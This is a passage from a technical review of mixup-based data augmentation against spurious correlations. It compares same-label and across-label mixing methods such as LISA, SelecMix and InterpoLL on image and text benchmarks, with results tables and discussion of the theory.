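| Same-label branch | 58.5% | 89.3% | 37.2% | 54.4% | 66.2% |
| Across-label branch | 71.2% | 90.5% | 35.2% | 49.6% | 70.3% |
| Both branches | 70.5% | 91.6% | 38.1% | 54.0% | 71.6% |

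The test sets for the first two datasets have no link between attribute and label, while the one for BFFHQ contains only exceptions. The same-label branch beat ERM everywhere, by 7 to 23 points in this table. Standard mixup did worse than ERM in five of the nine settings tested, which supports the team's warning that random pairs can make a bias worse. But the team did not test unrestricted same-label mixing, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing a label from that of differing in the attribute.

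SelecMix also looks for partners only within the current batch. For Colored MNIST, a batch has 256 images, or about 26 per digit. If 0.5% of images are exceptions, a given image has only about a 12% chance of having an exception among its same-label partners, so most pairs must combine two majority images. But when a batch does contain an exception, SelecMix can pair it with nearly every image that has the same label. With a perfect similarity measure, an exception would have the larger weight in about 12% of mixes, compared with 0.5% of the original images being exceptions.

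So SelecMix also resamples heavily, and Hwang and colleagues describe it as an implicit form of upweighting. They did not include a control that trains on the same pairs without mixing them. Damien Teney, who co-wrote the paper, later introduced that control in the study of selective mixup discussed above.

The gains were much smaller on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. The team used a pretrained network here and added the same-label branch to ordinary training as a small extra term. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points when the label was gender and the spurious attribute was age, and by less than one point for the other three combinations.

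### InterpoLL on text

Korakakis and colleagues provide the broadest test of same-label mixing with guessed groups. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model, on six English datasets:

- MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another
- FEVER, where it checks claims against evidence
- QQP, where it looks for duplicate questions
- FDCL18, a collection of abusive and ordinary tweets
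- CivilComments
- Amazon reviews

In MultiNLI, a sentence that shares many words with another usually follows from it. HANS is a test set designed to catch models that rely on this overlap.

InterpoLL mixes the final-layer representations of the texts. For a majority example, it replaces the representation z with

(1 − λ) z(majority) + λ z(minority),

where λ is at most one half and averages one quarter. Minority examples stay as they are. This differs from LISA, which trains only on mixtures.

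The table shows averages over five random seeds. A dash means the paper has no result for that combination. Group DRO uses true group labels to give more weight to the group with the highest loss.

| Training data | Measure | ERM | Standard mixup | LISA | Group DRO | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS | 62.4% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| FEVER | Accuracy on a shifted test set | 55.9% | – | – | 64.1% | 68.7% |
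| QQP | Accuracy on a shifted test set | 33.8% | – | – | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| FDCL18 | Minority accuracy | 35.6% | – | – | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| CivilComments | Minority accuracy | 63.5% | 66.9% | 70.7% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.4% | 53.9% | 53.3% | 55.2% |

InterpoLL ranked first on every dataset, including against eight other methods for reducing shortcuts, with only a small loss of accuracy elsewhere. It scored 84.6% on ordinary MultiNLI test data, compared with 84.9% for ERM. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.7%.

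Its lead over LISA was 3.4 points on HANS and 3.2 on CivilComments, with standard deviations below one point for both methods. This is impressive because LISA had group labels. However, LISA's 70.7% on CivilComments is lower than the 72.6% that Yao and colleagues originally reported, which would reduce the lead to 1.3 points.

The improvement over ERM also held for eight larger models. Accuracy on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5% for the largest, T5-3B. Across the eight models, the average gain on five shifted test sets was between 5.4 and 6.7 points. On GLUE-X, which tests models on data from new sources, InterpoLL averaged 72.4%, versus 69.4% for standard mixup and 69.3% for ERM. Training on MultiNLI took five hours instead of four.

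The clearest evidence that InterpoLL acts on a shortcut comes from an experiment with an artificial shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues added a prefix to each MultiNLI training example that gave the correct label with probability p and a random label otherwise. In the test data, the prefix always gave a random label.

| Value of p | Accuracy with ERM | Accuracy with InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1% | 80.3% |
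| 0.4 | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 60.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.8 | 55.9% | 72.9% |

InterpoLL made no difference when the prefix was unreliable, but it gained 17 points when the prefix was usually right. General augmentation would probably have helped at every value of p.

In another experiment, however, InterpoLL still beat ERM after the team removed the MultiNLI examples that supported two known shortcuts, word overlap and negation. It scored 71.9% to ERM's 54.3% on HANS, and 65.3% to 58.9% on ordinary test data. Either other shortcuts remained, or part of the benefit comes from something else, such as the extra use of hard examples.

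InterpoLL does not seem to remove the shortcut from the model. The team measured how easily another model could extract three shortcut features from the representations, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. InterpoLL scored 2.7, 2.5 and 2.5, and ERM scored 2.9, 2.5 and 2.7, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3, so the two are hard to tell apart. Several rival methods made the features easier to extract. Just Train Twice, for example, scored 3.9, 4.1 and 3.0.

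### How much of the minority example to use

InterpoLL gives the minority example less than half the weight in the mix, while SelecMix and group MixUp give it more than half. Each team has evidence for its choice.

Hwang and colleagues compared SelecMix with LISA using true attribute labels for both. Neither method changes the label when mixing same-label pairs, so they differ mainly in the mixing weight. Giving the partner more weight raised accuracy from 49.0% to 58.1% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, and from 63.2% to 67.7% on BFFHQ. It made almost no difference on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions (53.9% against 53.4%). Giving the exception a larger share seems to matter most when exceptions are very rare.

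Korakakis and colleagues tried four distributions for the minority example's share of each mix on MultiNLI. Drawing the share uniformly from 0 to 0.5 worked best. Drawing it uniformly from 0 to 1, or from either of two Beta distributions symmetric around one half, caused a "drastic drop in accuracy". They suggest that too large a share stops the model from fitting majority examples, while too small a share leaves it relying on the shortcut.

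The results may be compatible. InterpoLL also trains on unmixed minority examples, so its mixtures don't have to provide clear exceptions to the spurious correlation. The basic form of SelecMix trains only on mixtures, so some of them must give the exception most of the weight for it to remain clear. The datasets also differ, and neither team tested its mixing weights on the other's data.

The direction of mixing is harder to settle. When Korakakis and colleagues reversed InterpoLL, so that minority examples received some majority content, accuracy improved on majority examples and fell on minority ones. Group MixUp does essentially the same thing, yet Liu and colleagues found that it helped on BFFHQ:

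| Training | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|
| ERM | 56.87% |
| Group MixUp only | 63.22% |
| Logit correction only | 66.51% |
| Both | 69.67% |

The two findings don't quite contradict each other, because the reversed version of InterpoLL did worse than the normal version, but not necessarily worse than ERM. Only 0.5% of BFFHQ's training images are exceptions, few enough for a network to memorise easily. Mixing them with a different partner each time makes this harder. Liu and colleagues also measured the margin, meaning how decisively the network classifies an example, on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. Margins were larger for majority examples with ERM, but for minority examples with group MixUp. So diluting exceptions can be better than leaving them unmixed, even if it is worse than adding them to majority examples.

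The last variant of InterpoLL mixed majority examples with minority examples of a different label, and did worse than the same-label version. Korakakis and colleagues think such partners may bring in irrelevant features. A simpler explanation is that the two examples share the same spurious feature. On Waterbirds, for example, a waterbird on water would be mixed with a landbird on water. The background stays entirely water, so mixing does nothing to weaken the shortcut.

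### What wrong guesses do

A guess at which examples are in the minority group can miss some of them or include majority examples. Recall is the share of true minority examples included in the guess, and precision is the share of examples in the guess that are truly minority.

Just Mix Once works even with poor guesses about which images belong to the minority. After 40 passes on Waterbirds, the network had misclassified 268 images, of which 115 were true minority images, giving a precision of 43% and a recall of 48%. If the errors are spread evenly over the two labels, 43% of the resulting pairs combine different backgrounds, 56% combine two majority images, and 1% two minority images.

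With symmetric weights, a classifier that uses only the background would be right on 77% of these mixtures, compared with 95% under unrestricted same-label mixing and 50% with perfect guesses. Even bad guesses therefore weaken the shortcut considerably, provided they are better than chance.

However, accuracy depends on when the groups are guessed. Giannone and colleagues collected mistakes at different points in training and measured worst-group accuracy after mixing. It was 64.2% with mistakes from pass 10, 84.4% from pass 20, 87.5% from pass 40 and 81.3% from pass 100.

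Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, examined the kinds of errors more closely. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the attribute and needs a second dataset with different group proportions, such as a validation set. GIC searches for a feature that correlates strongly with the label in the training data but relates to it differently in the second dataset, as a spurious attribute should.

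In CelebA, 91.7% of GIC's mistakes were women misclassified as men, often because they had short hair. In Waterbirds, GIC often labeled water scenes with trees or branches as land. Some majority images therefore end up in the guessed minority group, such as short-haired blond women in the group of blond men.

This error is a problem for resampling because the extra copies then include more of the majority. Han and Zou argue that the same error harms mixing less and can even help it. Mixing a blond woman with a blond man is meant to blur the features that usually go with blond hair. Mixing in a short-haired woman may do this better than mixing in a long-haired man, whose hair preserves one of those features.

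Their results only partly support this. The table shows worst-group accuracy for two ways of using the guesses. "Mixing" means both branches of LISA. EI is an earlier method that searches for the data split that maximizes a group-based loss.

| Source of guesses | Waterbirds, extra copies | Waterbirds, mixing | CelebA, extra copies | CelebA, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of an ERM model | 83.8% | 82.1% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
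| EI | 81.3% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| GIC | 84.1% | 86.3% | 87.2% | 89.4% |

Mixing beat copying with GIC's guesses, but copying was slightly better with the ERM model's mistakes. Those were the least accurate guesses, so mixing should have had the advantage there if it were simply more tolerant of errors. Han and Zou's explanation may still hold for errors between images that look alike, but the claim that leaked images can be better than correct ones has little support. Mixing with GIC's guesses reached 89.4% on CelebA, practically the same as LISA's 89.3% with true labels, and was 2.9 points below LISA on Waterbirds.

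Resampling can also work when many majority images are wrongly flagged as minority. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), the detection step flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are true minority images, yet rebalancing with these guesses raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper argues that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to a majority image that the network already gets right does little harm. The result comes from one dataset and one random seed.

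A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the guess flags 480 images as minority, including all 240 true minority images, and each flagged image is counted ten times. True minority images then make up 26% of the data, compared with 35% if the guess were perfect and 5% without resampling.

For InterpoLL, the precision of the guessed minority group should matter more than its recall. If the guess misses a minority example, InterpoLL treats it as a majority example and mixes it with a guessed minority example, which does no harm if that partner is a true minority example. But if the guessed minority group contains many majority examples, InterpoLL will often mix two majority examples that share the same shortcut, which does not weaken the shortcut.

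Korakakis and colleagues report only recall, which ranges from 92.7% to 97.1% across four datasets and four kinds of guessing model, about twice the recall of Just Mix Once on Waterbirds. Han and Zou report over 60% for GIC on every dataset and over 80% on three of the four. A method can get high recall by flagging many examples, so recall is weak evidence of how many of InterpoLL's partners were true exceptions.

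The figures are also hard to reconcile with other results. A recall of 94.8% on CivilComments means that BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, misclassified nearly all minority training examples. Yet BERT-base with ordinary training classified 63.5% of minority test comments correctly. The guesses may come from very early in training, or the two figures may be based on different definitions of the minority.

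The choice of guessing model hardly mattered. Across six versions, including one that used the main model's own mistakes after two passes, accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% on HANS and between 73.2% and 73.9% on CivilComments. SelecMix's guesses also worked as well as the true attributes. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, its same-label branch reached 42.9% with guesses and 41.7% with the true attributes.

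Wrong labels are a particular danger because a mislabelled example looks just like an exception to the shortcut. Hwang and colleagues found that SelecMix still outperformed rival methods when they added random labels. When Korakakis and colleagues changed 5% of labels, InterpoLL scored 63.9% on HANS and ERM scored 38.1%. ERM's large drop is surprising, since 95% of the labels were still right. ERM's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI test data also dropped, from 84.9% to 41.8%.

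All these guesses assume that the shortcut is the easiest thing to learn, and they can fail if it isn't. Hwang and colleagues warn that SelecMix could then increase reliance on the shortcut, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance when this will happen. Their main datasets were built so that the assumption holds.

### Group labels used to choose the final model

Some of these methods train without group labels but still use them to decide when to stop. Just Mix Once uses a small validation set with group labels to choose both when to guess the groups and which model to keep. When Giannone and colleagues instead chose the final model by average accuracy, using guesses from pass 40, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 87.5% to 81.8%.

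Han and Zou found a similar dependence for GIC with mixing. Without early stopping based on validation groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.1% on Waterbirds and from 72.5% to 67.6% on CivilComments. Hwang and colleagues had no unbiased validation set for most of their benchmarks, so they followed earlier work and reported the best test accuracy during training. Someone with a new dataset and no group labels could not choose a model that way and would probably get lower scores.

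## Comparison with mixing across labels

Mixing across labels blends the labels as well as the images, so the network has to predict the proportion of each label. It can infer that proportion from the background for some pairs of images but not for others.

| Waterbird's share of the label | Water in the background, if both birds are on land | Water in the background, if the landbird is on land and the waterbird on water |
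|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% |

When two mixed images show birds with different labels but share a background, as in LISA's same-attribute branch, the label changes with the mixing weight but the background doesn't, so only the birds can explain the label.

When every landbird is pictured on land and every waterbird on water, the background always matches the label, so a network could label every image correctly by detecting water and ignoring the birds.

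### What random pairs do

Standard mixup produces far more pairs that differ in both label and background than pairs that differ only in label. Among 4,795 random pairs from Waterbirds, about 1,709 have different labels. Of these, about 1,542 (90%) join a landbird on land with a waterbird on water, 163 join birds on the same background, and 4 join images from the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

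The log loss shows how little the network gains from looking at the birds in those 1,542 mixtures. With weights drawn from Beta(2, 2), even a network that predicts the proportions perfectly has an average loss of 0.583, because the labels themselves are split. Always answering 50/50 gives 0.693. The background alone is enough to reach 0.583 when a landbird on land is mixed with a waterbird on water, but it cannot do better than 0.693 when the backgrounds match.

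Another way to compare the rules is to correlate the share of water in the background with the share of "waterbird" in the label, over all the mixtures that a rule produces:

| Pairing rule | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.87 |
| Standard mixup | 0.87 |
| Unrestricted same-label mixing | 0.91 |
| Different label, any background | 0.77 |
| Different label, same background | 0 |
| Same label, different background | 0 |

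Same-label mixing raises the background's correlation with the label to 0.91, but this does not make a linear classifier rely more on the background, because it strengthens the bird's correlation in the same way. Requiring mixed images to have different labels, without matching their backgrounds, helps only a little.

LISA's two branches both bring the correlation to zero, but they leave different amounts of variation in the background. In the Gaussian model that Yao and colleagues analyse, the same-attribute branch gives a classifier with a slope proportional to

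(Σ + (5/12)δδᵀ)⁻¹Δ

for Beta(2, 2) weights and equally common backgrounds. For cross-group same-label mixing, the fraction is 1/12. The difference arises because same-attribute mixtures are still either all land or all water, which gives the classifier strong evidence that the background is irrelevant. Cross-group mixtures all fall somewhere in between. In the earlier example with overlapping shifts, the worst-group error is 22% for same-attribute mixing, compared with 27% for cross-group mixing. When the shifts don't overlap, the two kinds of mixing give the same classifier.

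### Why mixed labels favour features that vary little

Mixing labels can also change which features a classifier relies on. *For Better or for Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2025) studies this effect for mixup and for label smoothing. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged but moves a little of the label to the other classes, so a waterbird's label might become 95% waterbird and 5% landbird.

With ordinary labels, a classifier can always lower its loss on a correctly classified image by raising its score, so a feature that separates the classes by a wide margin is useful even if its value varies a lot from image to image. With a label of 95%, the best score is ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, and a higher score increases the loss. A feature with the same value in every image of a class can produce that score every time, while one that varies will overshoot on some images and undershoot on others.

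Chidambaram and Ge illustrate this with two features. For one class, the first feature is spread evenly between 1 and 10 and the second is always 0.1. For the other class, the signs are reversed. Reaching a score of 2.94 with the second feature alone requires a weight of about 29, which weight decay (a penalty on large weights) discourages. They trained logistic regression models on 500 such points, and the models with mixup or label smoothing relied much more on the second feature than the model with weight decay did.

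The general result is about linear classifiers with two classes. It divides the input into low-variance and high-variance features and compares two kinds of training:

- Weight decay with ordinary labels: at least half of the squared length of the weight vector falls on the high-variance features. This assumes that for every direction among the low-variance features, some direction among the high-variance ones separates every example better.
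- Mixup or label smoothing: the weight on the high-variance features shrinks towards zero as the variance of the others does. This assumes that the low-variance features differ on average between the classes, and that the high-variance ones vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction.

For mixup, the result requires bounded inputs and covers any symmetric distribution of mixing weights except one that gives only 0 or 1. For neural networks and other nonlinear models, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the loss cannot get close to its minimum while the outputs vary a lot.

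The argument also applies when the low-variance feature is spurious. For example, if all the photographs of one class have the same studio backdrop, mixing across labels could make a model more likely to rely on the backdrop.

This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that standard mixup and ERM produce the same linear classifier. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues use squared loss, which penalises overshooting even when the labels are unmixed, so mixing the labels adds nothing new. Chidambaram and Ge also point out that mixup and ERM can agree on Gaussian data, whose range is unbounded.

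### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Chidambaram and Ge tested the theory by adding shortcuts to two kinds of image data. In the first experiment, they took two classes from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and replaced one number in every training image with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged and trained logistic regression models with 20 strengths each of weight decay, label smoothing and mixup.

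In the second, they gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own background colour, then swapped the colours in the test set. In the Colored MNIST dataset used elsewhere, the digits themselves are coloured. The backgrounds were very dark, with values of at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The model was a small network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units.

Both experiments, reported as charts, gave the same results. Test error was high at every strength of mixup and label smoothing, and much lower at every non-zero strength of weight decay. In the first experiment, the models trained with mixup or label smoothing relied almost entirely on the planted number.

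The experiments are weaker evidence against mixup than they first appear. In the CIFAR experiment, plain ERM without weight decay also failed, so mixup did worse than weight decay but not clearly worse than ordinary training. The mixup models still failed with a weight decay of 0.0005, but that is about a tenth of the smallest non-zero value in the weight-decay tests. The planted shortcuts were also deliberately faint and matched the labels perfectly, with no minority images. Chidambaram and Ge say that weight decay needs the faint backgrounds to succeed, whereas mixup fails either way.

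The same preference may be useful when the low-variance features are the right ones. On the unmodified CIFAR datasets, Chidambaram and Ge trained a ResNet-18 with weight decay and measured how much its internal activations varied within each class:

| Added to weight decay | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 activation variance | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 activation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
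| Nothing | 8.40% | 198 | 31.59% | 673 |
| Label smoothing | 7.96% | 33.0 | 28.55% | 54.7 |
| Mixup | 5.90% | 18.4 | 26.83% | 82.2 |

They describe the link between low activation variance and better accuracy as a correlation, not as proof of causation. The pattern also did not hold for a larger network, a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10. Its activation variance was 491 without mixup and 1,701 with it, although mixup still lowered the test error. The variance also differed enormously between runs.

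It is unclear whether the theory applies to Waterbirds, because the background contradicts the label in 5% of images, and lakes, oceans and forests vary a good deal. Yao and colleagues found that standard mixup increased the divergence between the network's internal representations of different backgrounds in Waterbirds, from 3.592 to 3.935, and of different ink colours in Colored MNIST, from 1.683 to 4.392 (on a different scale). But it reduced the variance of the test loss between domains, from 0.246 to 0.147 on Waterbirds and from 12.05 to 0.28 on Colored MNIST.

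### Does the argument cover same-label mixing?

The theorem about mixup does not carry over to same-label mixing. Its proof separates same-label pairs from different-label pairs. Same-label pairs, like ordinary examples, always push the score for the correct class up. Only different-label pairs pull the score back towards a limited value, and same-label mixing has none.

The theorem about weight decay still applies to same-label mixing. It assumes that a high-variance direction separates every example better than a low-variance one. If that is true of two waterbirds, it is also true of any weighted average of them, so the assumption holds after mixing too.

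A similar argument applies to the classifier with the widest margin, which linear models approach when they train for long enough on separable data without a regularization penalty. If a linear classifier classifies two images of the same class correctly with a given margin, it classifies their mixtures correctly with at least that margin. Because the mixing weights can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, the mixtures include near-copies of the original images. The widest-margin classifier is therefore the same with and without same-label mixing, even if every pair combines different backgrounds. This suggests that cross-group mixing could lose some of its benefit if a flexible model trains for a very long time, though nobody seems to have tested this.

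The variance argument applies to LISA's same-attribute branch, which mixes across labels. The background is not a risk there because it no longer differs on average between the labels. But the branch balances only the recorded attribute. If another shortcut, such as a watermark, correlates with the label and hardly varies, mixing labels might make the model more likely to rely on it.

### How same-label pairs can help with rare features

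Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion about mixup in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, and much of the benefit they find comes from same-label pairs. In their model, most images of a class contain a common feature, and a small share ρ contain a rare one instead. Their examples include brown and black cows. The rest of each image is noise, apart from faint traces of the common features.

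A simple network with ordinary training provably learns the common feature and memorises the noise in the rare images. It then misclassifies about half of the rare images at test time. With standard mixup, the test error is close to zero at some point during training.

Mixing helps because it puts the common and rare features in the same image, so learning one also strengthens the other. Early in training, the network gives each class a probability of about one half. If both images are cows, the label pushes the network towards "cow" whichever image has the larger weight. If one is a cow and the other is a horse, the label pushes the network towards "cow" when the cow has the larger weight and away from it when the horse does, and these pushes nearly cancel. The boost to the rare feature therefore comes mainly from same-label pairs.

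Chidambaram and Ge see no contradiction with their own theory, since both features in this model are constant and only the noise varies. However, both features determine the label, so the model contains no shortcut like the one in Waterbirds. The theorem covers standard mixup as a whole and does not prove that mixing same-label pairs would be enough on its own.

### LISA's two branches compared

Yao and colleagues tested each branch of LISA separately on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, with three random seeds. Both branches contributed to the combined result, and the same-attribute branch did slightly better than the same-label branch. The paper shows the separate scores only in a chart.

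They take this as support for their rule of thumb, which is to mix examples with the same attribute when the correlation is strong, and examples with the same label when it is weak or there are many domains. They reason that holding the attribute constant is especially useful when the correlation is strong, and that blending domains is useful when there are many of them.

CelebA doesn't fit the rule well. LISA's same-attribute branch did slightly better there than its same-label branch, even though CelebA's attribute is less strongly associated with the label than those of MetaShift and Amazon, where LISA uses only same-label mixing.

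MetaShift may be an exception. In the main experiment, the training photographs show cats on sofas and beds, and dogs in two other settings. No cat shares a background with a dog, so the same-attribute branch has no pairs to mix. Same-label mixing can still blend sofas with beds, but both indicate a cat. Yao and colleagues say that same-label mixing removes a spurious correlation "in cases where the pair of domains correlate differently with the label", and sofas and beds do not. This might explain why LISA reduced the divergence of the logits so little on MetaShift.

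The advice about many domains is also uncertain, because same-label mixing did poorly when Teney and colleagues tested it on CivilComments, which has eight identities.

### What each kind of mixing costs

Across-label mixing trains the network on images that belong to neither class. With Beta(2, 2) weights, about 30% of the mixtures have a label between 40/60 and 60/40. The useful signal is also weak, since recognizing the birds perfectly lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.583, whereas with same-label mixing it can lower the loss almost to zero. A mixture can also coincide with a real training example that has a different label, a problem for which Chidambaram and Ge cite earlier work.

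An experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that a network can benefit from mixing without learning to measure the exact proportions. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights for the images and the labels. In one version, they always mixed the images 70/30 and the labels 80/20. In another, they drew the two weights independently but always gave the same image the larger share of both. Both versions improved accuracy about as much as standard mixup did. The experiment did not test data with an added spurious correlation.

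Zou and colleagues also found that switching mixup off partway through training gave similar or better results. The network would then finish training on real images with unmixed labels. On Waterbirds, though, this would also bring back the original correlation between bird and background unless the groups were balanced.

The main drawback of same-label mixing is that it preserves the 77/23 split between landbirds and waterbirds, whereas every across-label pair contains one of each. In the earlier two-feature example, that split shifts the best decision boundary, so a classifier that ignores the background misclassifies about 34% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, instead of 16% of each. Mixing the pairs changes these figures to roughly 26% and 9%, because the classes overlap less and their sizes matter less.

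Drawing the two classes equally often easily corrects this, and LISA does so by drawing batches from every group. Mixing across labels has a different sampling problem. If the first image in each pair comes from the whole training set, pairing it with an image of the other class on the same background reuses the waterbirds on land about three times as often as pairing it with an image of the same class from another group, which gives the network more opportunity to memorise them.

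### Why vision and language seem to disagree

Most of the evidence for across-label mixing comes from images. It includes LISA's branch comparison and Teney and colleagues' finding that the same-background rule was the best kind of selective mixup on Waterbirds. The main evidence against across-label mixing comes from text, where Korakakis and colleagues found that InterpoLL worked better with same-label partners than with different-label ones.

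One explanation is that the two methods mix across labels differently. LISA changes the label along with the input, which stops the background from explaining the target. InterpoLL's published algorithm keeps the majority example's label, and the paper describes no change for the different-label version. Keeping that label would make the bird a weaker cue while leaving the shared background just as reliable, so we can learn little from the poor result about LISA's same-attribute branch.

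Differences in sampling probably explain another part of the disagreement. In Teney and colleagues' experiments, the same-background rule also balanced the classes, which gave it an advantage. Yao and colleagues' batches were already balanced, and the same-attribute branch did only slightly better in their experiments.

Whether the data are images or text also does not fully explain which kind of mixing works better. Across-label mixing did better on the CivilComments text data, while on the Yearbook portraits same-label mixing helped and across-label mixing did not. Which of SelecMix's two branches did better also varied between image datasets. The type of data may therefore matter less than whether the label changes with the input, whether the classes are already balanced, and whether both labels occur with the same attribute.

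## Comparison with plain augmentation and group balancing

Plain augmentation makes a new training example by altering a single existing one, for instance by flipping an image, cropping it or shifting its colours, and keeps the original label. Because it uses only one image, it cannot bring in a background from another. It also doesn't change each group's share of the training set. After flipping, 95% of waterbirds are still over water, and waterbirds on land still make up 1.2% of the training set.

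A transformation weakens a shortcut only if it changes the spurious attribute, which depends on the dataset:

| Transformation | Background in Waterbirds | Ink colour in Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Random crop | Stays land or water, but takes up more or less of the image | Stays the same |
| Random switch between red and green | Looks odd, but stays land or water | No longer predicts the label |
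| New random background | No longer predicts the label | Stays the same |

Cropping can either weaken or strengthen a network's reliance on the background in Waterbirds. A tight crop around the bird removes most of the background, but a crop that misses the bird can leave a picture of a lake labeled "waterbird", from which the network can learn only the shortcut.

### Measurements of plain augmentation

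Studies of spurious correlations rarely test plain augmentation on its own, and no recent one seems to report its separate effect on worst-group accuracy. *Corner Cases* (2025) comes closest, comparing two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one without augmentation and one with a strong combination of automatically chosen image changes, random erasing, mixup and CutMix.

The test images form four groups, apparently according to whether the object is in the centre or a corner and whether its background is original or random. The recipe raised accuracy in three groups but lowered it for objects in a corner with a random background, whatever their size. The paper suggests that standard augmentation does not account for spurious features and may highlight them. But the recipe includes two kinds of mixing, so plain augmentation may not be responsible for the drop.

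Results for whole classes are similarly uneven. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 with and without standard mixup. Mixup raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 80.4%, but 24 of the 100 classes got worse. Accuracy on beetles rose by 7.3 percentage points, while accuracy on dolphins fell by 6.7. Each class has only 100 test images, so some of the smaller losses could be chance. Lee, Lee and Kim also cite earlier work that found similar unevenness with crops and colour changes on ImageNet.

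Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving about 40% of the training data unmixed, which cut the number of classes that got worse to 18 and raised average accuracy slightly, to 80.7%. Leaving 40% of the images unmixed would also limit the loss of clear exceptions under unrestricted same-label mixing. In that case, 2.15% of waterbird examples would show only land behind the bird, compared with 0.25% when every image is mixed and 5% in the original data. InterpoLL goes further and never mixes the examples it classifies as minority.

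Augmentation that replaces the background does act on the shortcut in Waterbirds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a two-stage method that generates versions of each image with different backgrounds and trains a ResNet-50 to represent them alike, then trains a classifier with group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, or 89.6% without the first stage. The paper concludes that adding generated images is not enough. However, group DRO reached 90.6% on Waterbirds without generated images in experiments by Yao and colleagues, so the 92.5% and 89.6% results don't show how much the new backgrounds helped.

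### Why in-group mixing can help a little

In-group mixing is the form of mixup closest to plain augmentation, since it adds variety without changing the group shares or the correlation. The 56 waterbirds on land form 1,540 pairs, and each pair gives a different image for every mixing weight.

In-group mixing can also make a linear classifier rely slightly less on the background. In LISA's Gaussian model, mixing with Beta(2, 2) weights reduces the variance within each group to 60% of its original value but leaves the group means unchanged. The few examples with the unusual background therefore stand out more from the rest of their class.

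In the earlier example with one bird feature and one background feature, the background varies 1.19 times as much as the bird within each class. In-group mixing raises this ratio to 1.32, which makes the background less useful for predicting the class. Error on minority groups falls from 42% to 40%, and error on majority groups stays at about 8%. Unrestricted same-label mixing shrinks all the variation within a class equally, so it has no such effect.

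### LISA against simpler kinds of mixing

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with standard mixup and in-group mixing on four datasets. They also combined the two simpler methods with upweighting, which gives small groups more weight in the loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
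| Standard mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| In-group mixing | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Upweighting alone | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Standard mixup with upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| In-group mixing with upweighting | 71.6% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Without upweighting, in-group mixing beat both ERM and standard mixup on every dataset, even though it never breaks the spurious correlation. A rise in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a shortcut. Accuracy may rise because the extra variety makes small groups harder to memorise.

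Upweighting closes most of the gap between in-group mixing and LISA on three of the datasets. LISA's lead shrinks from 21.2 points to 2.1 on Waterbirds, from 31.0 to 1.5 on CelebA, and from 49.3 to 1.7 on Colored MNIST. The versions with upweighting are the fairer comparison because LISA draws a batch from every group.

Yao and colleagues conclude from LISA's remaining lead that it improves robustness more. The lead is consistent, but on Waterbirds it is small next to the effect of upweighting. Upweighting alone scored 88.0% there, and adding either simpler kind of mixing lowered the score. LISA scored 1.2 points higher than upweighting alone, a difference about the size of the standard deviation between runs. Its average accuracy was also lower, at 91.8% compared with 95.1% for upweighting alone.

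Mixing helped more on CelebA and Colored MNIST, where all three kinds improved on upweighting alone by 4.5 to 7.3 points. Even in-group mixing produced a gain in this range, so most of the improvement probably comes from regularisation, and the choice of which examples to mix accounts for only a point or two.

CivilComments is the exception. Compared with upweighting alone, adding in-group mixing improved accuracy by almost nothing, standard mixup lowered it by 3.1 points, and LISA raised it by 3.4 points. LISA used only cross-group same-label mixing on this dataset, so this is the table's best evidence that the choice of partner matters. The result conflicts with the poor one that Teney and colleagues got from the same pairing rule.

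The table has no row for unrestricted same-label mixing, so it cannot show whether that rule helps or harms when the shortcut is strong. Yao and colleagues did compare it with the other kinds of mixing on three datasets where domain and label are only weakly linked, using the same measures as before:

| Dataset | Standard mixup | In-group mixing | Unrestricted same-label mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
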